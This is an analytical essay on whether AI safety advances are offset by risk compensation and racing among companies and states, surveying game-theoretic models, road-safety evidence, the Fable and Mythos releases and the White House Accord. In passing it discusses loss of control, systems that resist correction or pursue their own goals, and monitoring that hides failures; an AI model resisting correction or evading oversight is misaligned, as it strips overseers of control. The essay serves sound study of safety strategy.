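Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of another model by Trager and four co-authors, is less pessimistic about safety research. It imagines a breakthrough that makes many AI systems easier to align with little loss of performance. Researchers tell every company and government about it, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

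In this model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows how much safety it can have at each level of performance. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But competition pushes companies to give up some of that safety for a better chance of beating their rivals.

A company stops trading safety for speed when it reaches a performance boundary, beyond which further gains cost too much. A reckless company is already there, so any safety improvement lowers its risk. A careful company is still below the boundary, so it can respond to a safety improvement by speeding up. Small improvements may therefore leave it no safer overall, and only an advance large enough to carry it to the boundary is sure to help. Safety research therefore does the most good when the companies using it care least about safety.

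Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice. In its model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance according to one particular formula. Total risk rises much more easily in Stafford and colleagues' model. A likely reason is that its states choose between a few distinct options, while the companies in the other model can adjust performance by small amounts. Decisions about AI can be of either kind. A company can widen an agent's permissions little by little, which seems more likely to offset only part of the safety gain. A military either requires human approval for each strike or does not, so a sudden jump in risk seems more likely there.

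A safety gain may also wear away as systems grow. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. If a developer multiplies both budgets by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

Here *α* and *β* measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When *θ* is large, the alignment tax is high. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, values the paper uses, and *θ* is 1.5, an alignment technique that doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster loses its whole effect once computing budgets grow sixteenfold. An advance that brought *θ* below 1 would have a lasting effect, because with these values of *α* and *β*, growth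 in computing budgets would then improve safety.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

Risk compensation requires someone to respond to a safety gain. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures can do harm even if nobody responds. The climber whose chalk only lets her fall from higher up illustrates an argument with four premises:

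1. AI will fail at some point. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

Together the premises imply that people should not take such measures. Cappelen et al. present this as a puzzle and consider three possible solutions.

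An optimist could reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. The argument's proponents reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and institutions, and that control becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. Using powerful AI to strengthen the safeguards does not reassure them, because the same abilities can do harm, and one brief lapse would be enough for that to happen.

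Others would accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage. The philosophers reply that such measures face the same obstacles and often postpone failure as well. They concede that measures that do both may still be worth having, just as handles fixed to the rock help a climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she falls.

The remaining reply is to count all the consequences, including what people learn from a bad first accident. They object that if safety measures make one climb worse, every later climb will be worse for the same reason.

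The first premise says that failure is certain, which would mean that only its size matters. If failure is avoidable, a measure that doubles the expected damage from a failure is still worth taking when it cuts the chance of ever failing by more than half. Failure can be avoidable even if some risk remains every year. For example, a risk that starts at 10% and halves each year adds up to only about 19% over all time. The optimist therefore only needs the risk to shrink quickly enough.

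Cappelen and Hawthorne have defended a related claim in a paper with Simon Goldstein, where they question whether humanity will survive powerful AI. Rory Svarc of Arb Research objects that they fail to show that very powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with people. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne return to the view that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Even if they are right, the first premise holds only if such conflict is unavoidable.

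The second premise also has a limit, which *AI Safety* acknowledges in a footnote. A fall from twice a fatal height is no deadlier than a fall from half as high. If AI can already kill everyone, postponing its failure adds years of life and may not make the end any worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that the main safety measure some researchers want is a halt to AI development, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful.

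A state that adds a monitoring system to an AI it would have used anyway becomes safer. But if the monitoring only hides small failures until the state depends on the AI, it may do more harm than good.

### Evidence from roads and racetracks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Economists call such risk compensation the Peltzman effect. *Notes on risk compensation* reports that many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010).

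In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, a taxi company equipped part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that over three years the taxis with these brakes had about as many accidents as those without them. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers noted that drivers with the new brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

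Trammell attributes the difference between ordinary roads and the racetrack to how much a driver gains from taking extra risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, while a commuter gets home only a few minutes earlier. Taxi drivers probably fall in between, since a quicker trip leaves time for another fare. If this is right, AI developers who expect the leader to take most of the market resemble racing drivers more than commuters.

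According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a 2000 review by Hedlund concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others, depending on whether people notice the safety measure, what effect they think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. An AI company is a good candidate for compensation on all four counts because it knows which safeguards it has installed, has usually tested them, has competitors that give it a motive to move faster, and decides for itself when to release a model.

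A study can easily miss the effect, because people take time to adjust. Drivers may need years to learn that their cars have become safer, and speed limits change later still. In the meantime, accidents become rarer. An alignment advance could likewise bring several safer years before companies or governments adjust to it, and those years could be valuable if rivals used them to reach an agreement.

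### Chatbots and the Mythos models

Trammell suggests that the AI industry may already have responded to one safety technique by taking more risk. Training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, makes models more reliable, so it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. OpenAI used the technique for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and people who work on AI safety have argued ever since about whether the technique sped up the field. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, argued in 2023 that it had made little difference to the pace, since companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful. His critics answered that ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money and attention into AI.

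That dispute is mostly not about risk compensation. Human feedback made chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass their makers. In the deployment rule, it both raised *G* and lowered *p*, and either change would have encouraged a release. Separating the two effects requires knowing whether OpenAI would have released an equally useful chatbot that it trusted less, and the public record is not enough to establish that.

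Anthropic's Mythos models are a clearer case because the company explained its reasons at the time. About 150 organizations received a preview of Mythos from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) explains that Anthropic had limited access because the model was so good at finding software security flaws.

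On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the release announcement, warned that without safeguards the model's abilities could cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore sent queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It deliberately made the safeguards strict enough to sometimes catch harmless requests, so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

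By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allowed the company to offer Fable to all users. The company had also expanded the programmes through which organizations can apply for Mythos and cut the price of both models by a fifth.

So access widened as safeguards improved, and the company linked the two. This is the first half of risk compensation, in which a safer product leads to wider use. The second half would be a rise in total harm, or at least a smaller fall than the safeguards alone would have produced, and the announcements contain no evidence of either. Total misuse depends on both the number of users and the chance that each does harm. The first 150 organizations were a select group, so the safeguards have to offset the added risk from users who are far more numerous and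 less trustworthy. Wider access also helps people who defend computer systems, and it earns money, which would have tempted Anthropic to expand anyway. These safeguards address misuse by people, and a company might respond differently to evidence that a model had become less likely to pursue goals of its own.

### From drivers to governments

It is harder to measure how much governments offset AI safety gains by taking more risk than to measure the same effect in drivers. Millions of drivers make the same choices every day, and the police count the crashes, but few governments will ever decide whether to deploy a decisive AI system, and nobody can estimate the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of losing control. Without that number, one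 cannot work out how much of a safety gain a government has offset.

Stafford and colleagues cite two cases in which governments traded safety for performance. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, though he knew that a foolish act further down the chain of command could start a nuclear war. During the Second World War, while the American military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents in the United States. Both cases support the assumption that states accept danger in order to compete, but neither shows a state taking more risk because its weapons had become safer.

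The laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the question because it varied how risky the unsafe option was. In the accompanying model, players who face little risk always choose that option, because its speed is worth more than the expected loss. At high risk, more of them play safe as long as others do. Human participants chose the unsafe option somewhat less often at the highest level of risk, but they did not become consistently bolder or more cautious as the risk changed, and their general taste for risk did not predict what they did. Their choices depended more on what the opponent had done and who was ahead.

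If governments behave like these participants, making AI safer will change their decisions less than the simple models imply, so more of the safety gain will remain. But the participants risked only their own payoffs in a game, and they had no advisers telling them that a new technique had solved the problem or generals waiting for permission to use the AI.

A commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that the idea applies to AI, because hardly anyone seemed to be holding back. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint but thought there was a good chance of more in the future. He has been partly right about AI companies, since OpenAI has paused some of its work and others have called for pacing.

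Fear of mistakes has done little to restrain AI development in general in the United States and China, but it may have more effect on autonomous weapons. If governments are still keeping people in control of these weapons because they fear mistakes, more reliable AI could remove that fear before the weapons are safe.

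## Why the pace of safety progress matters

Progress in alignment can make it less dangerous to develop AI faster than safety knowledge grows, or it can make that knowledge grow faster, and many advances do some of both. The controls that let OpenAI cut off a research model within 35 seconds only reduce the danger, because they limit the damage a poorly understood model can do but don't help anyone understand it.

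### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh imagine two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety is a threshold that represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

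There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm rises above it, both face a hazard rate *λ*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If development pauses, the hazard continues until safety knowledge improves enough to raise the threshold to the level of the existing systems.

A firm's profits grow exponentially with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and shrink exponentially with its rival's, at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, an extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7.

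Suppose that the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. The price of pacing then depends on what the rival does. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) instead of *α* − *β*, so each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the rival races regardless, a firm that paces gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because it slows down and gets no slowdown in return. These two amounts are the cutoffs that decide how the firms behave:

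- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting pacing is impossible. Either firm would do better by racing, however the other responded.
- If the hazard lies between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by abandoning the pattern alone.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and full-speed racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

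The table applies the cutoffs to two firms that start tied at the threshold, with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. The last two columns show which of the two patterns is an equilibrium.

| Speed of safety (*g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Hazard of 1.2 | Hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | pacing | racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | pacing | either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pacing | pacing |

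In the first row, a better way of containing misbehaving systems might cut the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4. Running ahead of safety is then a third as dangerous, and firms no longer keep pacing. Firms that paced faced no danger, whereas firms that race at a hazard of 0.4 have a 33% chance of disaster by the time they have gained one unit of capability and an 86% chance by five units.

If alignment research speeds up and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a firm that paces can develop at 70% of full speed instead of half. If both firms pace, they give up only 0.3 in growth to avoid a hazard of 0.4, so pacing becomes possible again. But a firm that expects its rival to race would still give up 0.6 by holding back alone, so racing also remains an equilibrium.

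Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead could pace until its rival catches up and then race again. If the rival races throughout, the firm earns about 1.5% less this way than by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety progress can therefore make an agreement to pace worthwhile for both firms without leading them to reach one.

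### Why fast safety progress may not end a race

In the table's last row, safety advances fast enough to rule out racing even at a hazard of 0.4, where any speed above 0.8 is enough. This result depends on the hazard jumping to its full level as soon as a firm passes the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a hazard that starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far a firm is past the threshold. In that case, racing can continue even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

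Racing firms pull away from safety at a speed of 1 − *g*. If *g* is 0.95, they pull away very slowly and spend a long time just above the threshold, where there is little danger. They also gain very little over firms that pace. The reward and danger of racing shrink together as *g* rises, so the choice between racing and pacing stays much the same.

The paper's illustrations use a discount rate of 3, which measures how much less the firms value later profits. With that value, and *α* and *β* as before, solving the equations shows how steeply the hazard must rise with each unit of distance:

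| Speed of safety (*g*) | Steepness needed for lasting pacing | Steepness needed to rule out racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| close to 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If the hazard rises by 2.5 per unit, faster safety progress can make pacing possible but cannot rule out racing. If the hazard rises by less than 2 per unit, no rate of safety progress will sustain pacing.

Even this limited result depends on the model's assumption that the hazard does not rise ever more steeply as capability pulls ahead of safety. If the hazard instead equals 20 times the square of the distance between them, the same payoff formulas make lasting pacing worth more than racing when *g* is 0.5 (0.40 against 0.37) but slightly less when *g* is 0.9 (0.476 against 0.481). Faster safety progress would then break up a pause, because racing firms would stay longer in the range where the danger is tiny. Such a steep curve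 is plausible for loss of control if a small capability lead is harmless but a larger one lets a system resist correction. Nobody has measured the curve, so the claim that faster safety progress favours pacing is weaker than the first table suggests.

Whether two level firms pause to let safety catch up also depends on how far capability is already ahead of it. With a constant hazard of 1.2 and *g* at 0.5, they will pause only if the gap is no more than about 0.09 units of capability. If the gap is larger, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so they race forever. With *g* at 0.9, they will pause at gaps of up to 0.25 units. Faster safety research therefore does more to bring about a pause if it comes before capability has gone far beyond what anyone can control.

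Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger comes late in a race and patient firms give it more weight. Threats can sustain pacing at moderate levels of hazard, where each firm holds back because the other would otherwise race forever. But if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, the only outcome is full-speed racing from the threshold, even when each firm can respond to everything the other has done.

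### Three companies and a finishing line

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that faster safety learning can make companies race harder. His model follows three AI companies from the point where AI automates the engineering of machine learning to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses one fixed split of its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three companies' future earnings.

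Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which is half of what the three companies stand to gain. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year's accumulation cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. Unlike in the two-firm model, the hazard never reaches zero.

When the companies race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule on speed, set to maximize the companies' joint payoff, that share drops to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

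The companies race so hard because each needs a large safety benefit to justify arriving a month later. Gan measures this benefit as the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it saves at least 0.0025, the cost of waiting a month for the money. A racing company demands about 0.083, or 33 times as much. It demands 0.005 more because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and another 0.075 because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. The two motives reinforce each other. The companies would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research without the contest, and 3.1% if the contest stayed but each company counted the full hazard of its own research.

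The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan states that they are not estimates of any company's abilities or of the actual risk. He assumes the 50% research share and then works out how strong the contest must be to produce it, so the model cannot show that real companies race this hard. If he lowers the risk of a full-speed race to 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the gap. If the risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race.

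### More safety research under competition

In the baseline, each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If every company had to spend 25%, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The companies would put the rest into capability research, leaving none to serve customers. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

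The common rule achieves this by nearly halting capability research for almost six years, which few governments or companies would accept. A milder version, which limits the delay to 12 months, brings the probability down to 47% with safety spending still at 5%. In this model, then, a year's delay lowers the probability more than a fivefold increase in safety effort does.

Gan then makes safety research more productive without changing what the companies spend on it. The table compares the risk if the companies keep a 50% research share with the risk after they adjust that share.

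| Productivity of safety research | Research share in the race | Risk if the share stayed at 50% | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times baseline | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% |

Above the baseline, the companies speed up as safety research improves, which offsets 26% to 34% of the gain. This is ordinary risk compensation, and total risk still falls. Below the baseline, the companies instead slow down as safety research improves, from 95% to 50% when its productivity rises from 0.75 to 1, so total risk falls by more than if their pace had not changed.

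Better safety research changes the value of waiting in two ways. Each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but there is less danger left to remove. When safety research is slow, the first effect is stronger, and an improvement gives companies a reason to wait. If safety research produced nothing, waiting would only prolong their exposure, and even the common rule would not slow them down. Once safety research works well, the second effect is stronger, and further improvement weakens the reason to wait.

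So the two models disagree less than they first seem to. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development below a safety threshold carries no danger, and a threshold that rises faster lets firms grow faster without crossing it. In Gan's model, no level of development is free of danger. Safety knowledge only makes disasters rarer, so faster safety research also makes it less dangerous to run ahead. The two-firm model fits better if researchers can say with confidence that systems up to some level of capability are safe, and Gan's fits better if they can only offer lower odds of failure. OpenAI's statement in November that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training suggests that Gan's model is closer to the present situation.

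The models of risk compensation examined earlier are less relevant to the pace of safety progress. In Trammell's model, the amount of safety work is fixed before the company chooses, so the company has no further progress to wait for. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, states can wait and learn, but the chance of learning is fixed at 25% per period and only the danger of deployment varies. Both models instead cover the effect of making a given step less dangerous. As Fudenberg and Koh also find, this can weaken restraint and raise total risk.

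### Restraint by one company and open publication

If one of Gan's three companies slows on its own to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three to go slowly would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

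If every company published its findings about capability immediately, the companies would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without anyone setting a limit. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would bear the whole effect of its work on the shared hazard, where before it counted only a third.

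Gan presents this as an ideal case. A delay before publication would give the publishing company a head start, and keeping research private would revive the competition. His model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings. This omission matters most for the United States and China. If American companies published everything, they would compete less with one another, but a Chinese company that read their work and kept its own secret would be better off. The US government, which already accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, is unlikely to encourage such openness.

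### The White House Accord

On September 24, 2026, Trump told reporters that he would not put the brakes on AI. Five days later, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to do the same.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

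1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

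The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though it states that lawmakers may eventually want to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

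In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it neither limits speed nor imposes penalties. A racing company still accepts a month's delay only in return for the same large reduction in hazard. The audits can reduce risk only by increasing the amount or quality of safety work. His calculations suggest that if the audits pushed every company to spend 25% on safety, the risk would still be 53.6%. They also suggest that if the audits made safety research more productive, faster development would undo about a third of the benefit or slightly less. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

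This conclusion follows almost directly from how the model defines speed, and it ignores that oversight can slow a company down by causing pauses. OpenAI paused in September because of its own monitoring, and that pause was still in force when the accord was signed. An outside auditor or a board committee could cause more such pauses. Companies in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot pause to fix problems, and he acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. Still, such pauses have lasted days or weeks, while the gains in his model come from a delay of a year or more.

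The accord also falls short of what Amodei, one of its signatories, had asked for earlier that month. Its outside evaluators resemble his first step, and its regular meetings could produce the safety standards in his second. But it does not include the limits on the rate of progress that he wanted alongside those standards. Competitors who agree to such limits may also come into conflict with domestic competition law.

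### From firms to states

Both models describe profit-seeking companies. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between firms and states would make pacing easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A government that also cares about its citizens' lives has more to lose, so it should be willing to pace at lower levels of hazard if its leaders believe the hazard is real.

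States may also care more about relative power than firms do. If *β* rises almost to the level of *α*, neither side gains much when both advance together. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1.9 and *g* at 0.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the upper cutoff stays at 1.0. Such rivals could pace at almost any hazard because they lose very little by slowing down together. Each still loses as much as before by slowing down alone, so racing remains just as stable. In a wider range of cases, the outcome then depends on whether each side expects the other to hold back, and Washington and Beijing have given each other little reason to expect that.

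The model's account of the leader is harder to apply to countries than to firms. In its pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold develops only as fast as safety allows while the laggard races to catch up, and both keep to that pace only once they are level. The leader therefore loses its lead. A firm may accept this because it keeps earning profits in a market it shares. But Trump objects to restraint because he thinks the United States is ahead, and even Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

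Enforcement also differs, because a government can impose a common rule on the companies within its borders, but nobody can impose one on two great powers. If the United States restrained all its companies and China restrained none, the closest case in Gan's model would be a single company slowing down while its rivals race on, which achieved about a quarter of the possible benefit. The comparison is loose, since Gan's companies are evenly matched and China might be behind. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also see each other's progress immediately, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for a time.

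Finally, in both models all rivals have the same safety knowledge. In one, a single threshold rises for both firms, and in the other, safety research is equally productive at all three companies. This is a strong assumption for rival states, because a government may keep an alignment method secret or be unable to use one that its rival has published.

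## What happens when only one rival advances

A government that keeps an alignment method to itself makes an accident with its own AI less likely. Its rival is then safer from a disaster that would harm both, but it faces an opponent whose AI does what its owner wants. The rival has fallen behind and may end up more frightened than before, which can make it dangerous.

### A worked example

An AI system that nobody can control threatens both sides. One that its owner can control threatens mainly the other side. The numbers that follow are illustrative. A shared disaster costs each side 1, and a rival's victory costs the loser 0.6, which is an enmity of 0.6. Before the advance, a deployment by the leader has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so the leader is cautious and deploys with a probability of only 20%. Afterwards the risk is 5%, and the leader deploys with a probability of 90%. The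 laggard's expected loss is

*d* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*)

where *d* is the chance that the leader deploys, *p* is the chance that a deployment causes a disaster, and *e* is enmity.

| Situation | Chance of disaster | Chance that the leader wins | Laggard's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| After it, leader deploys more | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.56 |
| After it, leader deploys as rarely as before | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

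The advance cuts the chance of disaster by more than half but more than triples the laggard's expected loss, over 90% of which now comes from defeat.

If the leader deploys no more often than before, the same advance helps the laggard. The laggard's average loss from each deployment falls from 0.80 to 0.62, so it gains as long as the leader's chance of deploying stays below about 26%. It also gains if the leader was already certain to deploy. A private alignment advance therefore threatens the laggard only if fear of an accident had been holding the leader back. That fear has restrained Washington and Beijing very little so far, so the alarming row of the table may describe a future in which they are more careful.

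The answer changes again if the laggard thinks defeat is worse than disaster. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. With an enmity of 1.2, the laggard's expected loss rises from 0.22 to 1.07 if the leader deploys more. It rises slightly, to 0.24, even if the leader deploys as rarely as before, because this laggard would rather see the leader's AI fail than succeed.

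In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney regards a misaligned American superintelligence as no better for China than American dominance, which amounts to an enmity of 1. The laggard then loses 1 whenever the leader deploys, whether or not the system is aligned, so it cares only about how likely the leader is to deploy. Close allies are at the other extreme. Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely, for example, that Britain would give up safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon. With an enmity below about 0.07, the laggard is better off after the advance even if the leader deploys 90% of the time.

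### The laggard's options

Suppose the laggard can cut corners and rush out a system before the leader deploys, and that without the leader's method this system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Before the leader's advance, the laggard's expected loss from waiting is only 0.16, so rushing is not worthwhile. After the advance, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.56, and rushing is worthwhile if it gives the laggard at least a 40% chance of victory. (In the remaining 10% of cases, the attempt fails harmlessly and the laggard faces the leader as before.) The total chance of disaster is then about 50%, compared with 10% before anyone had made any progress on alignment.

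The size of a potential disaster may do little to discourage a rival from deploying. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way, in which a rival that waits is still exposed to the other's accident. The harm from a disaster therefore counts against both waiting and deploying, and cancels out. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race at all and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's gain.

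The cancellation depends on the danger being the same whoever deploys, but a private alignment advance lowers it only for the leader. A laggard that rushes now replaces a deployment that has a 5% risk of disaster with one that has a 50% risk. If the leader was certain to deploy, and rushing brings victory unless it causes a disaster, rushing reduces the laggard's expected loss by 0.30 before the advance but only 0.12 after it. The advance therefore makes corner-cutting less tempting if the leader was already racing, but more tempting if the leader had been holding back and now deploys.

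A laggard that steals the leader's technology is less dangerous for everyone else than one that attacks. The Soviet Union stole key information from the Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an American superintelligence project could keep its secrets. A stolen model may have been trained to refuse to work against its makers, so the laggard would want the alignment method too. Delaney notes that a laggard able to steal models late into the race might never fall far enough behind to need to attack. But China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and may be unable to compete even with the same models.

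If theft fails, the laggard can threaten or attack the leader. In the example, an attack that is sure to stop the leader is worth making if the laggard expects to lose less from the conflict than from letting the leader continue. If the laggard would lose 0.4 in a conflict, attacking becomes worthwhile only after the advance. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. They see a dilemma for the leader, because poor security lets rivals keep up but good security gives them a reason to attack.

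The laggard can also negotiate, offering to limit its own AI and not to attack the leader's data centres. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would accept limits on its AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. However, a leader that has solved alignment gets less from such a deal because it no longer needs the extra time to make its system safe, so it will want something else in return.

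Finally, the laggard can give up, which is most likely if it is too far behind for a gamble to work.

### When laggards gamble

Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard cuts corners when enmity is high and its existing technology gives it a decent chance of winning. Strong enmity can partly make up for weak technology, and vice versa, but each has to exceed a minimum. In their race between two states, the leader's extra knowledge works much like a private alignment advance, because it lets the leader deploy technology as capable as the laggard's best at a much lower risk.

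In one of their settings, this version causes a disaster in 11% of the laggard's attempts and 1% of the leader's, and each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. Suppose also that 14% of attempts end the race, whether in victory or in disaster. The laggard then has only a 3% chance of winning each time it tries. Solving the model with these values gives the total risk of disaster:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Total risk while it is behind | Total risk if it catches up |
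|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | deploys | 41% | 7% |

The laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.8. Its attempts are almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to bring victory, but the leader will almost certainly win if the laggard waits. Once the laggard catches up, it can compete with the safer version and no longer needs to gamble.

Further alignment progress by the leader alone helps less than one might expect. If every version the leader can build became perfectly safe and the laggard's versions stayed unchanged, total risk at an enmity of 0.9 would still be about 22%, all of it from the laggard. In some other settings, the leader also takes more risk, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

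Total risk is often lowest when the laggard is too weak to have a real chance of winning, and it rises as the laggard becomes capable enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues infer that other countries could make a bitter race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead, though they would prefer that the rivals become less hostile to each other.

The model leaves out sabotage, so it understates the danger from states too far behind to catch up. A state that has stopped competing may still try to keep a rival from winning. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects because it can't compete in AI itself.

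The evidence from people is more limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had played unsafe could lose all earnings from the game. The chance of losing them was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

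Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The strongest predictor was the rival's choice in the previous round. If that choice was unsafe, the log-odds of the participant choosing unsafe were higher by 0.61 to 0.86, depending on the analysis. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose unsafe about 65% to 70% of the time.

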